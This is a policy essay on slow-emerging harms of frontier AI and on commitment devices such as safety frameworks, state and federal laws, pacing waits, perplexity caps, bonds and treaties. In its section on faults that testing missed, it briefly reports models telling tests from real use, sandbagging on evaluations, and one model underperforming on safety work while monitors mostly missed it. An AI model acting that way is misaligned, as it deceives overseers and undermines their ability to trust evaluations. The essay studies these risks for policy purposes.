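The study was observational, so another change at the same time could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

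Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss in Norway. Their 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The two studies used different measures of detection, so the changes are more comparable than the levels:

| Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI arrived |
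|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced, still using AI on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced, after AI was gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced, after AI was gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would make it a problem of reliance more than of lost skill. But their study was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss. Its results are consistent with a fall of as much as 24% in experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth.

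Even if the Polish result is right, patients could still be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain in detection of 8.1 percentage points from AI in 20 randomised trials. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when doctors use it and lowers it by 6 when they don't, overall detection improves as long as they use it in more than about 43% of examinations. This calculation may overstate the benefit, though, because in trials where the same doctors work both with and without AI, a decline in their unaided work makes AI look more helpful than it is.

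All the Polish doctors had learned the procedure before AI arrived. The late harm would be a generation of doctors who never learn to work without AI, and hospitals would discover this when the AI failed or was used on an unfamiliar case. There is hardly any evidence on that yet. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later performance among trainees taught with AI, but evaluated only six doctors. Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs further study, which seems about right.

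### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Bengio and colleagues cite national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no reduction in total employment from AI. But in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment has fallen among younger workers since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, while it has held steady or risen among older ones. A British study found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. Interest rates were also rising in 2022, which discouraged hiring, so it is uncertain how much of the change AI caused.

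When employers hire fewer juniors, young people who can't find work suffer at once, but the resulting shortage of experts develops later. In a hypothetical profession with 3,000 senior members, 100 retire each year and 100 juniors replace them after ten years of training. If employers cut junior hiring by 30%, there would still be 3,000 seniors after ten years, but only 2,700 after twenty. Even if employers then restored the old level of hiring, the number would keep falling for another ten years, to 2,400.

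Each employer saves the cost of training, but the resulting shortage of experts affects everyone who later needs one. Expecting automation can make the shortage worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and firms invest less in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. However, the shortage may matter little if AI can do the experts' work well by the 2040s, and employers are in effect relying on this, mostly without having decided to.

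### Could people lose influence without anyone taking it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also depend on people's work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century.

If AI became better and cheaper than people at most work, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of income, so consumers would have less influence over what the economy produces. A state that collected its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could spend part of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion. The economy might grow throughout, so ordinary statistics would not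 show that people were losing influence.

This argument is based on incentives, and no data yet show the process under way. The nearest precedent is the oil state, whose government can fund itself with oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. Some of these governments badly neglect their people, but Norway's does not, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario has every feedback making matters worse and society sliding towards catastrophe without real opposition. In the past, people have organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps triggered just by expectations of what it will do. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that people may notice the problem but fail to coordinate,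 because losing economic power also weakens their political power. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unnoticed decline seem less likely, but it gives no reason to think that resistance would succeed.

### Faults that testing missed

Some faults in a model appear only when people use it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. In experiments, some models have also done worse on tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing before release could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

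The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The comparison is good evidence that one model had this fault, but it is not evidence of lasting damage. The late harm would come if researchers relied for years on safety work that was worse than it looked.

Simpler systems have had hidden faults too. Sánchez describes a program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis. In a test by outside researchers, it scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Standard tests may also miss a fault. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which training language models to sound warm made them 10–30 percentage points more likely to give bad answers, such as unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Because many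 products in health care, finance and education run on the same few models, a fault in one model can affect many products before anyone finds it.

### Early harms and late benefits

Some harms of AI have been quick and visible. Bengio and colleagues document that criminals already use it for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody has systematic figures on how often.

Criminal groups and state-linked attackers also use AI to break into computer systems. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their software, and it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Agents also make accidents more dangerous, because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

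Fraud and cyberattacks are more like the Bayway deaths of 1924 than lead in exhaust, because they have identifiable victims and usually come to light fairly soon. Better defences against hackers would not help anyone find out whether doctors are losing skill, just as safer equipment at the lead plants did not reduce the lead in exhaust.

Some benefits of frontier AI will come late. A drug that researchers design with AI in 2026 still has to go through clinical trials, so it may not reach patients until the mid-2030s. A high discount rate therefore shrinks the value of future medicines as well as the weight of future harms, so it favours AI less clearly than it would favour a product with only early benefits.

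### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks comes slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage. The first edition of their report, in 2025, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that such measures might become entrenched, a danger Collingridge saw mainly in technologies.

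Rules for AI can become outdated as the technology changes. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, and these rules don't count that additional computing power.

But the dilemma is less harsh than it seems, because governments can act to get more evidence as well as to restrict AI. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of what they know private, and that companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are delayed or hard to trace. A government can require disclosure, or pay hospitals to measure how well doctors work without AI. These steps would do little harm if the fear proves unfounded.

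Waiting for evidence is more awkward with AI than it was with chemicals, because AI changes faster. Tetraethyl lead was the same substance in 1975 as in 1925, so fifty years of evidence applied to the same product. Pedersen and colleagues studied one version of one program, collecting data from November 2021 to June 2025 and publishing in June 2026. Frontier models change much faster than that, while major laws usually take years. In early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December, they often finished tasks that take a day or more.

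Rapid replacement limits the damage from a fault peculiar to one model, because the damage stops once the model is out of use, whereas a molecule of CFC-12 lasts about a century. But it also makes a good safety record weaker evidence about the next model, and it doesn't reduce harms that come from relying on AI in general. Those harms accumulate from one model to the next, as lead accumulated in the soil regardless of which company had sold the gasoline.

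### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have time to correct its mistakes. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. In their view, the speed of change depends less on how fast models improve than on how fast people, organisations and laws adapt. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, over drastic restrictions based on speculative risks.

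The surveys of firms fit this view well. The share of American workers using AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, but this is weaker evidence against the view than it seems, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week may count as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about an earlier survey, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

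The best reply is that some harms can occur before AI is widely adopted across the economy. A few criminals with a capable model can do damage even if ordinary businesses adopt it slowly. Bengio and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, in which case a few companies could transform the technology while most businesses are still experimenting with it.

Slow adoption also helps only if someone uses the time to look for harm. Leaded gasoline took 14 years to go from one filling station to at least 70% of American gasoline, which was long enough for a proper study of children, but nobody independent carried one out. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI will change most of the economy more slowly than its capabilities suggest. That would leave time to find and correct its harms.

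### Which AI harms can the older cases inform?

The older cases are most useful for harms that are small for each person, build up with use and are easily mistaken for something else. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with the family of chemicals that includes DuPont's PFOA. One of its examples is hiring software that always ranks certain applicants slightly lower. No single rejection proves the bias, and the company may hold the only data that would. The comparison is imperfect, according to the essay, because small changes can make a model much safer or more dangerous, and restrictions on AI can restrict speech.

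| Possible AI harm | Closest case | What carries over | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of unaided skill | Leaded gasoline | Small losses go unnoticed unless someone independent of the seller measures them | Adults can practise a skill again, but children cannot undo lead exposure |
| Too few trained juniors | Antibiotics | Each user gains while the cost falls on everyone, and a ban would throw away large benefits | AI may eventually replace the missing experts |
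| Hidden faults in widely used models | CFCs | Automatic checks can miss what nobody expects, as NASA's software did with the ozone hole | A developer can quickly replace a model that it runs itself |

The cases are of little use for understanding cyberattacks and fraud, where policing and computer security are better guides. They are also a poor guide to gradual disempowerment, because lead, CFCs and resistant bacteria did great damage without weakening the public's ability to vote for a ban. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society that waited for clear evidence of disempowerment might by then have lost much of its power to respond.

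## Which commitment devices could carry over to frontier AI?

If clear evidence of some AI harms may come too late, governments and developers have to decide in advance what they will do and make it hard to back out. By December 2026, most of the devices that governments use for drugs, mines and carbon emissions had a counterpart for AI, at least as a proposal. The oldest of these AI counterparts dates from 2023, so none has a long track record.

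### Developers' promises to stop

A frontier safety framework is a set of triggers that a developer writes for itself, naming dangerous capabilities in advance and saying what it will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It promised to pause training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The best-known frameworks have since become more conditional:

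| Developer | Early promise | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training until the required safeguards are ready (2023) | Delay if it leads the race and also thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Deploy no model that is still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards (2023) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
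| Google DeepMind | Prepare safeguards for models that reach critical capability levels (2024) | Following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules (2025) |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* in 2026 that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place. But competition was always the most likely reason a developer would want to break the promise to stop, so a promise that makes an exception for competition commits the developer to very little.

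Clauses about competitors also make one company's promise depend on another's. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of weakening their safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. If each developer is allowed to copy the least careful one, the others may then weaken theirs too, whereas unconditional promises would still bind them. OpenAI's clause is narrower, since the company says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

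A promise still has some effect even if its maker can amend it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to the model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping with weapons. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* studied three technologies that people held back despite their value: nuclear power, geoengineering, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It concluded that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when they support enforceable rules. The first AI safety frameworks relied on norms without such rules.

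The thresholds in these frameworks mostly concern sudden disasters, such as attacks with biological weapons. Doctors losing skill or companies training too few juniors would not trigger them. A trigger for that kind of harm might be a yearly test of how well radiologists in a sample of hospitals read scans without AI, with a stated response if the results fell by a tenth. No developer could run such a trigger alone, because the loss would come from the use of many companies' products.

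### Laws that hold developers to their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made the frameworks enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework if it uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. The developer can still withdraw a promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

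New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of the 15 days California generally allows. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

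An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Without an audit, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it followed its framework. The audits do not start until 2028.

SB 53's fines are small for a large company. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

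The EU has kept to its timetable for those models but not for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education and medical devices. Legislators postponed the main rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. They did so because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. But some of the slow harms would probably appear in hiring software and medical devices, so the delay affects the part of the act most relevant to those harms.

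Congress can also override state laws. A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, the idea of overriding state laws had lost support, and none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

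### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they require:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
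|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a release requires | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | The regulator could require them |

The MONITOR Act has the strongest default, because a model would stay unreleased if the government did nothing. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. A later administration could drop the current informal practice far more easily than it could repeal a statute.

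The SAFE AI Act would do the most to control development inside the companies. Its regulator could require "meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Kydland and Prescott recommended such a delay for tax rules, but it suits AI badly because developers may replace their best models several times in 18 months.

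None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

### Waiting periods

The leaders of the AI companies have proposed some devices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a law based on risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control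 over the pace of development.

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. These steps put the company at a real disadvantage in a close race, but it can end the experiment whenever it likes.

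Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He calculates that if people can no longer stop AI after six more generations of models, six such waits would delay that point by only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the longer waits that Amodei wants for the whole industry would delay it by 12 to 18 months. These estimates assume that developers make no progress during the waits, although they could use the time to build data centres or improve their methods with older models.

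A waiting period is hard to check from outside a company because an inspector would have to know when training finished, whether the model was much more capable than the last one, and what the company's researchers were using it for. It therefore depends on having evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic has begun to allow voluntarily.

### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that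 broke it.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first main stage of training. A model reads a text and gives a probability to each word or part of a word before seeing it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n items that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers can use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who thinks perplexity is a better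 basis for limits than computing power, because much of the progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's figures, but objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code through trial and reward. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could meanwhile find better ways to train models.

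Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can miss differences in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, with a likely range of 16 to 34 months. This may overstate the slowdown, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

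Despite these objections, a regulator could still use perplexity alongside tests of what finished models can do, and Pachocki himself suggests combining it with other measurements. But kilograms of CFCs were a much better quantity to limit, because producers could not change how much damage a kilogram did, whereas developers can train a model to be more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

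### Is pacing a form of regulatory capture?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies, Hallas reported in September (*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). Sacks holds developers responsible for making their products safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Karpf wants much stronger regulation than Sacks does but shares some of his suspicion, because Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

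The charge of favouring the leaders is fair for some rules but not others. An audit that costs $5 million takes 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.01% of one earning $50 billion, so expensive paperwork favours the leaders. A wait before using the best model for research has the opposite effect. It holds the leader back most, because the leader has the most to gain from that model, and it gives others time to catch up. A limit on capability could also help rivals catch up, but it would protect the leaders if no one else could afford to prove that their safeguards were adequate.

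The proposers' motives are weak evidence about whether a rule is good. DuPont stood to profit from replacing CFCs, but replacing them was still worthwhile. The safer response is to keep AI companies from choosing the thresholds, which is harder when almost everyone who understands the systems works for them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean, so lawmakers who suddenly want it may adopt a flawed version.

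### What 90 days can reveal

A waiting period can expose a problem only if the problem or an early sign of it appears before the period ends. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. If 90 days of testing would expose 60% of such faults and testers find nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the fault causes no visible damage for five years and nobody knows what early sign to look for, the chance is still 20% when the wait ends.

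Waiting periods are therefore suited to finding faults such as a model's deception of its testers or its ability to break out of a secure computer system, and they give developers time to improve security. They are almost useless for finding out whether a generation of doctors will learn to work without AI, because even six 90-day waits total only about 18 months, while the shortage of experts in the earlier example took twenty years to reach its first 10%.

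This limits the proposals but does not refute them, since Amodei designed the wait to prevent a loss of control over self-improving AI. A government that adopted the wait would still need another device for slow harms, and might be less inclined to create one if it thought "pacing" had dealt with AI risk.

### Liability and insurance

Liability does not expire after a fixed number of days or months, so it could in principle cover late harms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

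A test of reasonable care works poorly for a harm that nobody foresaw, because a developer in 2046 could truthfully say that its precautions in 2026 had been normal. The EU's new product liability rules don't require proof of carelessness, and they cover AI and other software that goes on sale from 9 December 2026. But they compensate people only for injuries and for damage to property or data, so a trainee who never became a skilled radiologist would have no claim.

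Compulsory insurance would be limited by what insurers can supply, and they would struggle to offer many times the cover that OpenAI already has. A law that demanded $10 billion of cover might in effect ban frontier AI, even though no regulator had decided to ban it. A claims-made policy bought in 2026 would also pay nothing for a claim made in 2046, unless the law required the developer to keep renewing it or buy cover for later claims.

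### How large should a bond be?

A bond avoids the problem of a company that no longer exists when the bill arrives. None of the AI laws described here requires one. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, payable in twenty years, and that safe investments earn 3% a year above inflation. The money needed today to pay the whole bill is

$20 billion/1.03²⁰ = $11.1 billion

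Multiplying $11.1 billion by the 10% chance of harm gives an expected cost of $1.1 billion. A bond of that size would make the developer take the risk seriously, but it would grow to only $2 billion by the time payment was due, enough to cover a tenth of the damage. A bond of $11.1 billion would cover all of it, but there is a 90% chance that the money would be tied up for two decades and never needed.

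Ten developers with the same risk could each pay $1.1 billion into a shared fund, which would hold enough to cover one disaster. If their risks were independent, there would be a 26% chance of two or more disasters, which the fund couldn't fully cover. If all ten had copied the same faulty method, the fund would either go unused or cover only a tenth of the damage.

The regulator could reduce the bond as evidence arrived. Suppose that half of all harmful models would show signs of damage within ten years, and that this one shows none. The chance of harm falls from 10% to about 5.3%. The original $1.1 billion has grown to $1.5 billion, but the expected cost is now about $780 million, so the regulator can return roughly $700 million. The prospect of a refund gives the developer a reason to pay for good monitoring, though someone independent would have to do it. The security should be cash or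 government debt, because shares in an AI company might be worthless just when the public needed the money.

These calculations are easy, but their inputs are close to guesses. Nobody can estimate, even within a factor of ten, the damage a frontier model might cause other people in twenty years, whereas an engineer can measure a mine and price the work of filling it in. No bond could compensate anyone for human extinction. A modest bond could still help cover serious but limited damage and pay for research into it.

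### Could there be a Montreal Protocol for AI?

Several conditions that made the ozone treaty work are missing for AI, or only partly present:

| What helped with CFCs | The position for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Few producers | Few companies train the most capable models, but others release downloadable models that follow some months behind |
| Substitutes | Older models can do many of the same jobs, but nobody sells a safer product that does everything the newest ones do |
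| A quantity that officials could count | Chips are countable, but dangerous capability is not |
| Measurements that could expose cheating | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose is hard to see |
| Trade restrictions on outsiders | A few countries control the supply of advanced chips |
| Large gains from acting alone | Experts disagree about whether acting alone helps |
| Limits that members could tighten by majority vote | No treaty exists to tighten |

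Compliance would be harder to verify than it was for CFCs, but verification may be possible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work suggesting that inspectors could use chips to check compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. AI Impacts argues that everyone can see a nuclear reactor under construction, but a data centre training a new AI model may look like one updating a search engine.

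Chip exports are the obvious thing for an AI agreement to restrict, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print their finest details. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join because those that joined escaped them. The United States, however, restricts chip exports to China to keep it behind. If China expected those restrictions to continue after it signed an agreement, they would give it no reason to sign.

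Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety and also keep its export controls. These aims conflict if chips are the best thing America has to offer China. Smuggling also weakens the controls as bargaining leverage. According to Hashim and colleagues, in December 2026 members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

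The greatest difference between CFCs and AI may be what a country gains by acting alone. The United States expected to benefit from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. Suppose two AI developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The combined risk is 19%, and it falls to 10% if one stops. On these figures stopping alone is clearly worthwhile, which is roughly Häggström's position. But if the other developer responds by cutting corners and its risk rises to 20%, the total risk is slightly higher than if both had continued as before. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Neither side can prove its case, and a treaty is hard to negotiate while governments disagree about whether restraint helps or hurts them.

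Small agreements may come first. The United States and China have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would not limit AI development, but the ozone negotiations also began with a 1985 agreement that committed countries only to research and cooperation.

### Rules that fix today's errors in place

The best argument against binding rules is that nobody yet knows which rules are right. AI Impacts reports that safety rules raised the cost of building an American nuclear plant tenfold, and argues that by reducing the number of plants, they also made it slower to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The size of the effect is disputable, but the mechanism is plausible. Opponents of geoengineering experiments have argued that the technology has not been shown to be safe, while helping to block research that could test its safety.

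A 2027 AI law written around perplexity could push the whole industry towards reinforcement learning. A licensing system designed for today's chatbots could fit later systems badly, and the companies that had paid to comply would defend it. Officials who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delayed cure would have little reason to loosen the rules.

How much an early mistake would cost depends on the kind of rule. Gan studies rules that fix the shares of computing power a developer gives to capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the AI reaches a level above the top human experts in 18 months. The chance of catastrophe depends on the accumulated hazard H:

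P = 1 − e^(−H)

In the main scenario, H is about 1.39 at full speed, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, roughly halves H and lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the same policy would lower it to 14%. These figures rest on judgments about risk and are not forecasts.

Gan then asks what happens if the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Within the range of possibilities tested, this makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety research also makes models more capable. This exception matters because safety and capabilities research often overlap. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the roughly 18 months of rapid progress, so the analysis doesn't cover later harms.

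A fixed share also needs someone to enforce it. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised amount.

A legislature can reduce the risk of lasting errors by fixing duties in law and leaving the numbers adjustable. SB 53 makes a state agency recommend updates to its definitions every year, and the European Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law. But this flexibility also lets officials raise a limit because of lobbying rather than good evidence. Requiring them to publish their reasons and get an independent opinion, as Britain does for its carbon budgets, makes this harder but does not prevent it.

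### Which devices survive best?

For late harms, compulsory disclosure and independent audits carry over best. Some laws already require them, they do not require anyone to predict which harm will appear, and a badly designed reporting rule does far less damage than a badly designed ban. They do not prevent harm by themselves, but every stronger commitment device depends on the information they provide.

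Approval before release comes next, because it protects the public even if officials do nothing. But tests before release will miss most late harms, so the approval would have to expire. Developers replace their models so often that it would make more sense to renew a developer's licence every few years, based on evidence from all its models in use, than to renew approval of each model.

Bonds and liability rank third. They are the only devices here that would still give a developer a reason to care about what happens in 2046, but the size of the bond is a guess and many slow harms have no victim who could sue. Waiting periods and capability limits rank lower for late harms but would rank much higher for sudden dangers, such as losing control of a self-improving system.

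A treaty would probably achieve more than any national law if governments could agree on one and verify compliance, but by December 2026 they had hardly begun. Voluntary frameworks rank last because the companies they bind can rewrite them. They have been most useful as drafts for legislation. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of rules a few of them first wrote for themselves.

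## Could frontier AI deployment be made reversible?

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. It is much harder to undo what people built, decided or failed to learn while using the model. Once a model is publicly available for download, nobody can recall it. A law requiring AI deployment to be reversible would therefore have to specify what must be reversible and how quickly. Lawmakers have already had to deal with this for nuclear waste and genetically modified crops.

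### Nuclear waste that people can take back

France plans to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste about 500 metres underground at Cigéo, a site in the east of the country. A 2016 law defines reversibility there as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the store, or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. This includes being able to remove containers already underground.

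The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023) also sets out requirements in the law that officials can check. The store must begin with a pilot phase in which every container stays easy to retrieve and the operator practises retrieving some. Its reversibility must be reviewed at least every five years, and the licence must guarantee reversibility for at least 100 years. The store stays open unless Parliament passes a law allowing it to close permanently.

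Environmental groups challenged the law because the guarantee can end after a century, while the waste will stay dangerous for far longer. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law. But it also held that lawmakers who risk serious and lasting harm to the environment must preserve future generations' freedom of choice (Marolleau 2023, *Compliance of radioactive waste repository with the French Constitution*).

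Reversibility can conflict with safety. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, requires the underground waste store to be safe in the long run without monitoring or maintenance, since nobody can guarantee that either will continue. Sealing the tunnels helps achieve this but makes the waste harder to retrieve. Keeping the waste easy to retrieve means that people have to keep guarding and maintaining the store. Global Chance (2024), a critical report on the project, concludes that future generations could remove all the waste only before the final closure, and only if the tunnels stay unsealed until then. The operator expects the final closure near the end of the 22nd century.

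The French promise is untested, because full-scale disposal will not begin until about 2040–2050, according to the American Nuclear Society's *France's Cigéo repository receives satisfactory safety review*. It may also be hard to enforce. A submission from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour to a public debate (2026) argues that without concrete measures, Parliament and the courts would lack objective criteria for judging whether the repository was still reversible.

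### What retrieval costs when nobody planned for it

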